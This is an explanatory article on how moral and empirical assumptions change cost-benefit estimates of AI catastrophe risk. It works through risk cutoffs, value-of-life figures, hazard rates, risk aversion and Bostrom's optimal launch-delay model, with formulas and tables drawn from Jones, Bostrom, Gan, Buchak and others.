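# How Moral and Empirical Assumptions Change Cost-Benefit Estimates of AI Risk

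## How cost-benefit analysis is applied to AI risk

Cost-benefit analysis of AI risk weighs the gains that advanced AI might bring, such as faster economic growth, cures for disease and longer lives, against the chance of an AI catastrophe, in which advanced AI kills everyone or humanity permanently loses control. Public officials use the same method to decide whether a crash barrier or a limit on air pollution is worth the money. Economists and philosophers have extended it to the much larger decisions of whether and when to build AI that outperforms people at nearly every task, and how much to spend on making it safe. Their published answers range from accepting almost any risk to accepting almost none. Most of this variation comes from a few inputs, some of which are facts that nobody knows yet and others moral judgements that more data would not settle.

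In 2026 these calculations became part of a public argument about pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development to give safety research more time. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) addressed the worry that guardrails would make the United States lose its enormous investment in AI. He was not very worried about that loss. By his reckoning, the money invested so far amounts to a year or two of economic growth, whereas the gains and losses from AI itself could run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. Earlier that year, in May, Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, gave a lecture on the same theme, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He argued that economists know how to study recessions and wars because output falls and then recovers, but after extinction there is no recovery,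 so the loss is everything that would have followed.

### Four kinds of answer

All these calculations compare a world where advanced AI arrives on some schedule and with some precautions to one where it arrives later or never. Without advanced AI, people still die of ordinary causes and face risks from nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Analysts treat different parts of the decision as open, so their answers take different forms.

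A risk cutoff is the highest probability of AI catastrophe at which adopting AI is still better than not adopting it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) calculated cutoffs for a social planner, a hypothetical decision-maker in welfare economics who adds up everyone's well-being. The planner chooses whether to adopt an AI that speeds up growth and may lengthen life but carries a one-time risk of human extinction. Calculating the cutoff does not require an estimate of the actual risk. That estimate is needed only afterwards, to compare with the cutoff.

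Comparing only launching now with never launching leaves out the option of waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) therefore looked for the launch date that gives people alive today the longest expected remaining life, adjusted for quality. Waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer, but people who might have lived to benefit from it die in the meantime. To find the best date, an analyst needs to know how fast the danger falls over time, which the cutoff does not require. Bostrom deliberately restricted the exercise, and he warns in an opening note to the online version that an all-things-considered answer would have to include other important factors.

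Governments also have budgets to set. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, took the arrival of advanced AI as given and worked out what share of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's yearly output) a society should spend on reducing the danger. The best share is the one at which the last dollar withdrawn from consumption buys a fall in extinction risk worth exactly as much as the consumption would have been. Here the extra input is the effect of money on risk. (Jones wrote both papers as a Stanford professor. According to the author note to Jones's *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article from the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he has been on leave since 30 June 2026 as a paid employee of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.)

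The remaining kind of answer is the cost to AI users of a safety guarantee. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled an AI developer that divides its computing power among paying customers, research into stronger models and research into safety. A regulator promises that the monthly danger will stay below a ceiling and that no advance will arrive more than a set number of months late. Keeping both promises takes computing power away from customers, and the cost is the value of the services they lose. The model follows two proposals from the same year. The AI Futures Project suggested capping the existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future value) that each leading company may impose, for example at 1 percent a month. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that slower capability gains could give safety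 work another year or two. Gan reports the cost and the remaining danger without converting one into the other, so readers still have to decide what the extra safety is worth.

These studies define catastrophe differently. Jones and Bostrom model the death of everyone. Gan models an irreversible loss of human control, and in the main scenario counts the risk only during a limited period of AI development. A risk cutoff calculated for universal death therefore can't be applied unchanged to a loss of control that leaves most people alive.

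### Expected value and the price of a small risk

Analysts combine uncertain outcomes using expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 has an expected cost of $100.

Not everyone accepts the rule's consequences. Jones points out at the end of *The A.I. Dilemma* that his model treats the certain death of 10 percent of the population and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equally bad, because each person faces the same chance of dying. Many people feel that the second is worse, and building that view into the model could lower the cutoff. Counting future people is one way to distinguish the two cases, since only extinction prevents them from ever living. Leigh notes in the Australian Treasury lecture that calculating expected value requires probabilities, and that nobody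 can estimate these for an unprecedented event the way an actuary estimates the odds of a house fire. He keeps the method anyway because, he argues, economists would otherwise have no disciplined way to account for the size of the loss.

Economists also convert deaths into dollars, using the value of a statistical life. This is the amount people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one death. Suppose that each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. The figure summarizes how people trade money against small risks and doesn't put a price on any particular person. The US government generally uses $10 million when it sets health, safety and environmental rules, according to Dave Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school.

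With that figure, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. Jones compares this with average US output of about $85,000 per person a year. Paying more than a year's output can make sense because the money protects all the years a person has left, and people could spread the cost over a decade or two. For a 40-year-old with 40 years to live, $10 million comes to $250,000 per year of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones compares that with average consumption of around $40,000 and concludes that Americans value a year of life at roughly six times what they consume in it.

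The same multiplication for eight billion people, at $10 million each, gives $80 quadrillion, which indicates the scale of the sums Wolfers had in mind. That total is better treated as an order of magnitude than as an estimate, because it applies an American figure to people who mostly earn far less and could not pay that much. The value of a statistical life also describes only small risks. Someone who would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death usually cannot find $5 million to avoid a 50 percent chance. For large gambles, Jones compares welfare directly and uses the dollar figure only to set the value of a year of present-day life relative to the things money buys.

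None of this requires any view about future generations. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues for much more public spending based on the interests of present people alone. It puts an average US citizen's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade at about 1 percent, the same risk as in the $100,000 example. It leaves out future people deliberately, because many voters do not believe that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, and a government that acted as if it would be would have to impose extreme sacrifices on the living for minuscule reductions in risk. The choice is therefore partly about what a democracy can accept, and someone who thinks future people matter a great deal could agree with it.

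### Hazard

Some dangers last for years, and the chance of disaster then depends on how long people are exposed. The hazard is the chance per month or year that a harm happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, whereas probabilities do not. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month that lasts a year. The cumulative hazard, H, is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is

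P = 1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 11 percent.

The world survives the year only if it survives every short interval within it, so its chance of survival is the product of the chances for each interval. That product is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. When H is small, it nearly equals P, the probability of catastrophe. As H grows, P falls further below it, and a 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. A hazard, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. A hazard of 1.2 a month means roughly a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within the month if it stays at that level.

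The conversion also lets analysts move between time spans. Shulman and Thornley start from a 17 percent risk of global catastrophe over a century from the three sources together. If the hazard is constant, this becomes 1.85 percent per decade. That is slightly more than a tenth of 17 percent because the risk in later decades counts only if no catastrophe has already happened. Ordinary mortality works the same way. Someone with a constant 1 percent annual hazard of death can expect to live another 100 years, and in general a constant annual hazard m gives a remaining life expectancy of 1/m years.

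### A formula for the risk cutoff

A small worked example shows what each input does. Suppose humanity either builds advanced AI, which ends in success or catastrophe, or never builds it. The choice then depends on six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Empirical part | Moral part |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Probability of AI catastrophe if development goes ahead | All of it | None |
| A0 | Value of remaining life per living person, without advanced AI | How long people will live, and how well | How much later years count against earlier ones |
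| A1 | Value of remaining life per living person, with successful AI | How far AI lengthens and enriches lives | What extra wealth and extra decades are worth |
| F0 | Value of future people without advanced AI, per living person and in the same units | How many people will live, how well, and whether other disasters prevent them | Whether their existence counts as a gain, and how large a one |
| F1 | Value of future people with successful AI, in the same units | The same facts in a world with AI | The same judgement |
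| k | Retained value: the share of the long-term future's value that survives a misaligned takeover, a loss of control to AI systems whose goals their developers did not intend | What such systems would do with the future | Whether what they made of it would have value |

Going ahead is better when

(1 − x)(A1 + F1) + x k F1 > A0 + F0.

The left side is an expected value. With probability 1 − x the technology succeeds, living people get A1 and the future is worth F1. With probability x there is a catastrophe, in which living people get nothing and a fraction k of the future's value remains. The right side is the value of doing without AI. Multiplying out the left side and collecting the terms in x gives

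A1 + F1 − x (A1 + (1 − k) F1) > A0 + F0,

and so the risk cutoff is

x* = (A1 + F1 − A0 − F0) / (A1 + (1 − k) F1).

The numerator is how much better success would be than a world without AI, and the denominator is how much better success would be than catastrophe. If the cutoff x* is zero or below, no risk is worth taking. If it is above 1, going ahead is better even if catastrophe is certain. These interpretations hold only if the denominator is positive. It can be negative if someone expects the long-term future to contain more bad than good. The inequality then reverses, and x* is no longer the highest acceptable risk.

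Two published cutoffs are special cases of this formula. When F0 and F1 are zero, it reduces to x* = 1 − A0/A1, the form of Bostrom's simplest model. He gives each year of life a quality weight q and each person a constant hazard of death m, so A0 = q0/m0 and A1 = q1/m1. The cutoff in *The A.I. Dilemma* is the case where k is zero and Jones adds the welfare of living and future people into one total.

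The numbers in this example are placeholders, not estimates. Let A0 be 1, where one unit is the remaining life of an average living person, or $10 million at the US value. If successful AI doubles that value, A1 is 2. With no weight on future people, the cutoff is (2 − 1)/2, or 50 percent. Now suppose future people count for 100 units per living person whether or not humanity builds AI (F0 = F1 = 100), and none of that value survives a catastrophe (k = 0). The cutoff is then 1/102, just under 1 percent. The two calculations use the same forecasts about AI and differ only in the weight they give to people who do not exist yet.

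An analyst can also fix x and solve for the break-even value of another input, which is the value at which the recommendation changes. If x is 10 percent and future people count for nothing, going ahead is better if successful AI raises A1 above 1.11. With the same x, F0 and F1 at 100, and k at zero, A1 has to exceed 12.2.

The table's columns separate empirical and moral inputs too neatly. Only x is entirely a question of fact, and even there the analyst must first decide which outcomes count as a catastrophe. A1 combines a medical forecast of how long people could live with a judgement about how much better off a person is with ten times the income. Economists try to infer that judgement from how people behave, which makes it partly a matter of evidence, but whether a planner should adopt the preferences people reveal is a moral question. Wolfers drew a similar line when a listener asked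 how society should share the gains from AI. He replied that the word "should" makes this a question of ethics rather than economics, and that his doctorate gives him no additional authority on ethics.

The formula omits, among other things, disasters that humanity survives while keeping control of its affairs and any uncertainty about the six inputs. It also assumes that living people get nothing after a catastrophe, which is right for extinction but too pessimistic for a loss of control that they outlive. Finally, it holds x fixed, while the other kinds of calculation let it vary. In calculations of an optimal delay, x falls as safety research proceeds, but some of the people who would have enjoyed A1 die during the delay. In calculations of a safety budget, x falls as spending rises, but the spending reduces what living people consume.

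## Risk aversion and the value of extra wealth

The worked example assumed that successful AI doubles the value of a living person's remaining life. Whether extra wealth could do that depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. An extra $1,000 matters more to someone living on $10,000 a year than to someone living on $100,000, and economists measure the strength of this effect with a curvature parameter, gamma (γ). People with a higher gamma are also warier of gambles, because the dollars they could win are worth less to them than the dollars they could lose. In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, raising gamma from 1 to 2 cuts the extinction risk worth accepting from 33 percent to 4 percent.

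### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the 2023 working paper, which appeared in the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, Jones begins with a society that can switch an AI on and later switch it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate g, and the annual hazard of human extinction is δ. After T years, consumption has risen from c0 to c0·e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. The planner picks the T that maximizes

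e^(−δT) · u(c0·e^(gT)),

where u(c) is the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from a year of consuming c, and death counts as zero. Population size and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best T.

Running the AI a little longer costs δ·u(c) in expected utility, because everyone might die. It gains g·c·u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. The planner should stop when the cost catches up with the gain, which happens when

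v(c) = u(c) / (c·u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side, v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, about 6 for the average American today. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume in it, until they have too much to lose to keep taking the risk.

Jones uses growth of 10 percent a year, five times the long-run US rate, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He tries annual extinction risks of 1 and 2 percent and calls both "completely made up". At 1 percent, g/δ is 10. Since v(c) starts at 6, the planner runs the AI until v(c) reaches 10. At 2 percent, g/δ is 5, so the planner never starts. The break-even annual risk is 10/6, or about 1.7 percent, regardless of gamma.

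Gamma determines how long the AI runs once it is on. Jones uses the standard utility function

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1.

He measures consumption in multiples of today's US average and sets the constant ū so that v(c) is 6 at that average. When gamma is 1, v(c) = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 after consumption grows by a factor of e^4, or about 55. When gamma is 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after consumption rises by only 57 percent.

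| Gamma | Years the AI runs at 1% annual risk | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted | Years at 2% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

For comparison, US output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. The top row is also sensitive to small changes in the assumed annual risk. With gamma at 1 and an annual risk of 1.5 percent, the same rule allows less than seven years of AI, with a total risk just under 10 percent. Nobody can estimate the hazard of an unbuilt technology to within half a percentage point a year, so the 40-year figure is more useful as an indication of how much risk log utility (gamma = 1) can justify than as a plan.

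### Why infinite wealth justifies little risk

When gamma is above 1, utility can't rise above ū, because the second term of the utility function is negative and approaches zero as consumption grows. With gamma at 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold. The average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum utility that consumption could provide. With gamma at 1, utility has no ceiling, but each extra unit requires almost tripling consumption.

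Jones's second model, the one behind his risk cutoffs, shows what the ceiling does to a one-time choice between adopting AI and never adopting it. In the extreme case, success brings a singularity, which here means infinite consumption at once. If AI leaves ordinary mortality unchanged, the risk cutoff is

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g0/R).

Here v is 6, its value today, g0 is the growth rate without AI, 2 percent a year, and R is the discount rate on future welfare, also 2 percent a year in Jones's baseline after allowing for births and deaths. With gamma at 2, the first fraction is 1/7, the share of maximum utility that people do not yet have. The second fraction is 1/2, because growth without AI would close part of that gap anyway. Their product, the cutoff, is 7.1 percent. With gamma at 3, the fractions are 1/13 and 1/3, and the cutoff is 2.6 percent.

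Growth of 10 percent a year instead of a singularity gives cutoffs of 4.9 and 1.9 percent, so going from very fast growth to limitless wealth adds only a couple of percentage points at most. Near gamma = 1 it matters enormously: at 1.01 the cutoff goes from 35 percent to 93 percent. At exactly 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. (Longer lives would raise the cutoffs at gamma 2 and 3 to between a quarter and a third, since extra years do not run into the ceiling on consumption, while a lower discount rate without longer lives would reduce them.)

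The worked example assumes that A1 is 2, which now looks demanding. If AI changes only consumption, which would otherwise stay constant, then doubling the value of life requires a 400-fold rise in consumption when gamma is 1. When gamma is 2, no amount of wealth can raise A1 above 1.17, so most of the doubling would have to come from longer lives or from something else that money does not already buy.

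With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and no weight on future people, going ahead with AI is worthwhile only if A1, the ratio of welfare with AI to welfare without it, exceeds 1.11. To reach that threshold, consumption must roughly double if gamma, the measure of risk aversion, is 1, and triple if gamma is 2. If gamma is above 2.5, even unlimited wealth does not compensate for a one-in-ten chance of death.

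### Evidence on gamma

The figure of 6 for the value of life is based on data about what people pay for safety. Gamma has less empirical support because Jones does not estimate it. He concentrates on values of 1 and above because a large literature in macroeconomics does so, and he finds it unappealing that a planner with gamma at 1 or below would accept almost certain extinction for a chance of infinite consumption. That is a reason to doubt low values, but it is based on his judgement of what they imply, not on a measurement of anyone's preferences.

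Health spending offers some indirect support. Bostrom cites a 2007 paper in which Robert Hall and Jones argued that as societies get richer, extra consumption loses value quickly while extra years of life do not, so they spend a growing share of income on health. A gamma above 1 would produce that pattern, but other things would too, such as new treatments becoming available. The pattern alone also does not distinguish a gamma of 1.5 from a gamma of 3.

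The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) puts people's measured gamma at around 1.5 but gives no source. If that is right, Jones's equations give about eight years of AI and an 8 percent total risk in the first model, and a cutoff of about 17 percent for a singularity. That cutoff is more than twice the one at gamma 2, so a disagreement over gamma that would be minor in most of economics matters a good deal here.

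Even a well-measured gamma would describe only choices over incomes that people have had. The ceiling concerns consumption tens or hundreds of times higher, possibly including goods that nobody can buy today. Using a single constant gamma means assuming that the curve keeps the same shape at those levels.

The utility function also has to keep that shape at lower levels of consumption, and it clearly fails there. With gamma at 2, utility reaches zero at one-seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that life on less than that is no better than death. A large part of humanity lives on less and clearly values being alive, so a function fitted to the average American can't settle how much risk the whole world should take. Jones draws a milder conclusion, that poorer people would be more willing to gamble. With gamma at 2, someone on half the US average values a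 year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and would start the AI at any annual risk below 4 percent.

### Three kinds of caution

Gamma describes how fast extra wealth loses value as a person gets richer. People also call themselves risk-averse when they give extra weight to the worst that could happen, or when they dislike acting on unknown odds. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) separates these attitudes, which affect a decision about AI differently.

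She illustrates extra weight on bad outcomes with a trip to the beach. The trip is worth 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, with probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 percent, so its expected utility is 4. The same trip is equivalent to a guaranteed 2, an 80 percent chance of 1 more, and a 40 percent chance of another 3. A cautious person might value each kind of weather the same but give the improvements less weight, for example by squaring their probabilities to 64 and 16 percent. The trip is then worth 2 + 0.64 + 0.48 = 3.12.

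In the worked example, with A1 at 2 and no future people, this attitude changes the condition for going ahead from 2(1 − x) > 1 to 2(1 − x)² > 1, which lowers the risk cutoff from 50 percent to 29 percent. Someone could therefore value each extra dollar and year of life as much as the last and still be much more cautious than an expected-value calculation implies. On Buchak's account, such a person is rational. Defenders of standard expected utility theory disagree because they hold that each outcome should be weighted by its probability.

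Unknown probabilities, which decision theorists call ambiguity, need separate treatment. Under the rule Buchak uses, a person calculates expected utility with the most optimistic and the most pessimistic credible probabilities, then takes a weighted average of the two results. Suppose the risk of AI catastrophe could be anywhere from 10 to 70 percent. The expected utility of going ahead with AI is then between 1.8 and 0.6. Equal weights give an average of 1.2, which is higher than the utility of 1 without AI. Putting three-quarters of the weight on the pessimistic case gives 0.9, which makes going ahead the worse option.

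These two attitudes can lead to different choices. Buchak compares three programmes with the same expected utility: a steady one that is certain to do a little good, an "existential insurance" that slightly lowers the chance of disaster, and an "existential lottery" that slightly raises the chance of something wonderful. Someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes ranks the insurance first and the lottery last. Someone averse to ambiguity ranks the steady programme first, because nobody knows how much the other two change the odds.

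Spending on AI safety resembles the insurance, so a cautious person may support or oppose it depending on which attitude is stronger. Building AI for its benefits resembles the lottery, except that AI might also protect against other disasters. Extinction may not be the worst outcome, and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that strong aversion to terrible futures can count in favour of extinction.

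Laura Duffy roughly quantified such reversals in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), a report for Rethink Priorities, a research organization that compares charitable causes. She modelled several attitudes to risk, including two that are easy to confuse. Donors may want to avoid the worst states of the world, whoever causes them, or they may want to avoid the chance that their own donation achieves nothing or does harm.

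The table below shows her scores for four projects. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000 spent, and each additional point means ten times as much benefit. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. Comparisons work best within a column. The two existential-risk projects have effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years, and the riskier one is more likely to fail or backfire.

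| Project | Expected value | Avoiding the worst states of the world | The same, with strong aversion to ambiguity | Avoiding a donation that fails or does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier existential-risk project | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Safer existential-risk project | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The riskier project falls from first place to last because it will probably prevent no catastrophe and might cause one. Risk aversion need not be extreme to have this effect. Suppose a donor can either save 10 people for certain or take a gamble that might save 1,000. The gamble has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above 1 percent. If the donor would take it only at a chance of at least 3 percent, Duffy's model of that degree of risk aversion rules out every existential-risk project she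 considered.

She says many of her inputs are guesses, and the projects are generic, so the signs of the scores and the large gaps between them are more reliable than the exact values. The wish to avoid a wasted donation also makes more sense for an individual donor than for a government. People who die in a catastrophe lose the same amount whether or not a public programme had tried to prevent it. Rethink Priorities (2026) still included risk attitudes among the uncertainties it modelled for its Cross-Cause Fund, which spreads donations over health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks.

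### Curvature over years of life

Bostrom applies curvature to years of life instead of consumption. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately. The worked example has the same gamble when A1 is 2 and the risk is 50 percent, so anyone who would refuse the coin flip should want a lower cutoff.

He takes his value of gamma from health economics. Studies of how people value different lengths of life typically find that utility rises with duration raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85, which corresponds to a gamma between 0.15 and 0.35. His main case uses 0.26. This gamma is not comparable with Jones's, because it concerns a different good. Since it is below 1, it implies no ceiling on utility. Doubling a lifespan multiplies its utility by 2^0.74, or 1.67, whatever its original length, so the cutoff in the coin-flip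 example falls from 50 to 40 percent.

Many people would presumably refuse a 40 percent chance of immediate death too. Someone who would accept at most 10 percent either has a gamma of about 0.85, which is far outside the measured range, or gives extra weight to the bad outcome in the way Buchak describes. Bostrom's model does not represent that extra weighting separately.

In his timing model, curvature lengthens the best delay. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With a 3 percent discount rate and life after AI twice as good as life now, the best launch date is 6.7 years away without curvature and about 8.4 years away with gamma at 0.26. The longer delay lowers the risk at launch from 25 to 21 percent. More generally, he finds that curvature shrinks the range of cases where immediate launch is best but does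 not transform the results. An alternative utility function gives broadly similar dates, though they can be considerably later when the potential gain is very large.

Bostrom discounts later years and then applies curvature to the discounted total, which may count impatience twice. If people in the original studies valued long lives less partly because they were impatient, the measured curvature already includes some discounting.

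### Deaths of some people and the death of everyone

All these forms of caution concern what happens to each person, so they don't change Jones's assumption that a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Bostrom makes the same assumption when he says that the probability of doom can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objected that Jones leaves out the true arguments against extinction and therefore greatly overvalues options that risk it.

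One apparent remedy is to assume that social value rises less than proportionally with population. If it rises with the square root of population, the certain loss of 10 percent of people reduces social value by about 5 percent, while a 10 percent chance of extinction reduces its expected value by 10 percent. harsimony tested versions of this idea, assuming that AI brings infinite consumption and doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The cutoff was 52 percent when value rose in proportion to population, 36 percent when it rose with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent with a more sharply curved function.

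The direction of the result is informative, but the numbers are not reliable. The logarithm of a population of zero is minus infinity, which would make any chance of extinction unacceptable. To avoid this, harsimony scores extinction as zero and sets today's population to 1. The logarithm of 1 is also zero, so the people now alive contribute nothing to the total.

A more basic problem with the remedy is that the square-root curve lowers the cutoffs by making extra people less valuable, not by making extinction worse. Losing some people counts for less than before, while losing everyone counts the same. If AI doesn't change the size of the population, the population's value multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the cutoff stays where it was.

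The planner becomes more cautious about extinction only if the calculation includes a loss beyond the deaths of the people alive at the time, such as the end of human culture or the absence of later generations. If that loss is worth two units per living person, the cutoff in the worked example falls from 50 to 25 percent. This loss enters the formula in the same place as the value of future people, F0 and F1.

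## The size of AI's benefits and the cost of delay

Wealth alone justifies little risk unless gamma is close to 1, so estimates that favour accepting large risks usually depend on the assumption that advanced AI will also lengthen lives. That assumption also makes delay more harmful, because people who die before advanced AI arrives miss out on the extra years.

### Longer lives in Jones's model

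In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones assumes that, without AI, 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. In one scenario, successful AI halves that rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table below shows the risk cutoffs when AI raises consumption growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, when it halves the death rate, and when it does both. Jones reports the first and last columns of cutoffs, and the middle column follows from his equation.

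| Gamma | Faster growth only | Halved death rate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 28.3% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

With gamma at 2, halving the death rate raises the cutoff about five times as much as quintupling the growth rate. Jones attributes this to mortality and existential risk being "in the same units". A person loses the same thing by dying of cancer as by dying in an AI catastrophe, so the planner can compare the two directly, without converting dollars into welfare. In his simpler model, where the danger lasts as long as the AI runs, cutting the ordinary annual death rate by half a percentage point would exactly offset an annual extinction risk of half a percentage point.

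The middle column stays near 25 percent because deaths account for half of the 2 percent a year by which Jones discounts future welfare, so halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5 percent. Before counting any change in consumption, the cutoff is then 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent. Abolishing death would raise the cutoff to 50 percent.

Some of this gain goes to people who do not exist yet. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever, and the planner counts the additional people. He also considers a world with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, to show that his result doesn't require faster population growth. In that world, doubling the lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. This version also counts people born long after the decision.

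### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom counts only people alive today. He puts their average remaining life at 40 years, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If superintelligence goes well, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching now is better than never launching if

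(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which gives a risk cutoff of 97 percent.

Bostrom describes the 1,400 years as conservative, since AI might also prevent many accidents and infections. Still, it requires treatments that stop ageing in everyone, so he also considers a gain of only 20 years. In terms of the quality weights q and death rates m from the first section, his cutoff is 1 − q0·m1/(q1·m0), which gives these results:

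| Quality of life after AI | Cutoff if people live 1,400 more years | Cutoff if people live 60 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97% | 33% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 67% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93% |

In the worked example, A1 is 35 for the longer life and 1.5 for the shorter one, if quality of life stays the same. If the calculation also includes future people, valued at 100 units per living person, and a catastrophe would destroy all of that value, the cutoffs fall to 25 percent for the longer life and about half a percent for the shorter one.

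The averages also depend on everyone getting the treatment. If only one person in ten lived another 1,400 years and the rest lived 40, the average would be 176 years and the cutoff 77 percent. If only one in a hundred did, the cutoff would be 25 percent. Maximizing the average would even favour killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live 1,400 years, because the average would then be 42 years instead of 40. The model gives the same score to a gamble that everyone faces equally and the sacrifice of chosen victims, although the gamble is easier to defend.

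These calculations assign catastrophe a value of zero, although some people fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude. If a catastrophe were as bad for each person as 40 years of ordinary life are good, the 97 percent cutoff would fall only to 94 percent, but the 33 percent cutoff would fall to 20 percent. The 97 percent cutoff changes less because it assumes a benefit of 1,400 years, which is so large that most other assumptions have little effect on the result.

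### A rule for how long to wait

Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. Let P be the chance that launching today would kill everyone. A launch gives each person (1 − P)/m1 expected years of life. By waiting a year, people gain a year of ordinary life, and safety research lowers the risk by some amount ΔP, which adds ΔP/m1 years. However, a share m0 of them die during the year and lose their chance of a much longer life, at an average cost of m0(1 − P)/m1 years. Waiting is worthwhile if

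1 + ΔP/m1 > m0(1 − P)/m1,

or, after multiplying through by m1,

ΔP > m0(1 − P) − m1.

People should wait as long as the risk falls each year by more than their yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small credit for the year they live while waiting.

Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a constant fraction g of the remaining risk each year. In continuous time the risk then falls at rate rP, where r = −ln(1 − g). Substituting rP for ΔP shows that people should launch once P has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). This agrees with the formula in his appendix for the best delay,

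t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)],

where p0 is the initial risk. If the logarithm is zero or negative, immediate launch is best.

If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, research removes about 5 percentage points of risk during the first year. The loss from the deaths of people who would have benefited is equivalent to about 1.2 points, so waiting is clearly better. The yearly reduction in risk and the yearly loss from deaths become equal after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19 percent. The table gives delays for other starting points.

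| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

When safety research is very fast, the risk is soon low enough to launch. When it is very slow, waiting buys little, and a launch at 50 percent risk is better than decades of ordinary deaths. Long delays are best only when the initial risk is high and research is slow but not useless. With no safety progress at all, the model recommends launching immediately at a risk of 95 percent, because a 5 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years. At 99 percent the chance is worth only 14 years, and the model recommends never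 launching. (Bostrom also studies safety progress that speeds up and slows down, which mainly affects when a pause is most useful.)

A higher quality of life after AI has little effect on the best length of delay. In the 50 percent example, making that life infinitely good shortens the best delay by only about three months, and so does extending that life from 1,400 years to a million. Once life after AI is worth far more than ordinary life, the best delay depends on the danger at launch and the chance of dying first, so adding more value doesn't change the delay. This is why Bostrom finds that the effect of quality "saturates".

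Quality of life affects the best delay much more if AI extends life by only 20 years. In the same example, the best delay is 19.5 years if quality stays the same and 13 years if it doubles. Waiting does less harm than it would if success brought 1,400 years of life, because people who die before the launch miss less.

### How many people die during a delay

A constant death rate of 1 in 40 means that about 200 million people, or 2.5 percent, die each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, under 0.8 percent of the world's population. Both can be consistent with an average of 40 remaining years of life because death rates are low for most people now alive and rise as they age. The constant rate puts too many of their deaths in the next few years, so it overstates deaths during a short delay about threefold.

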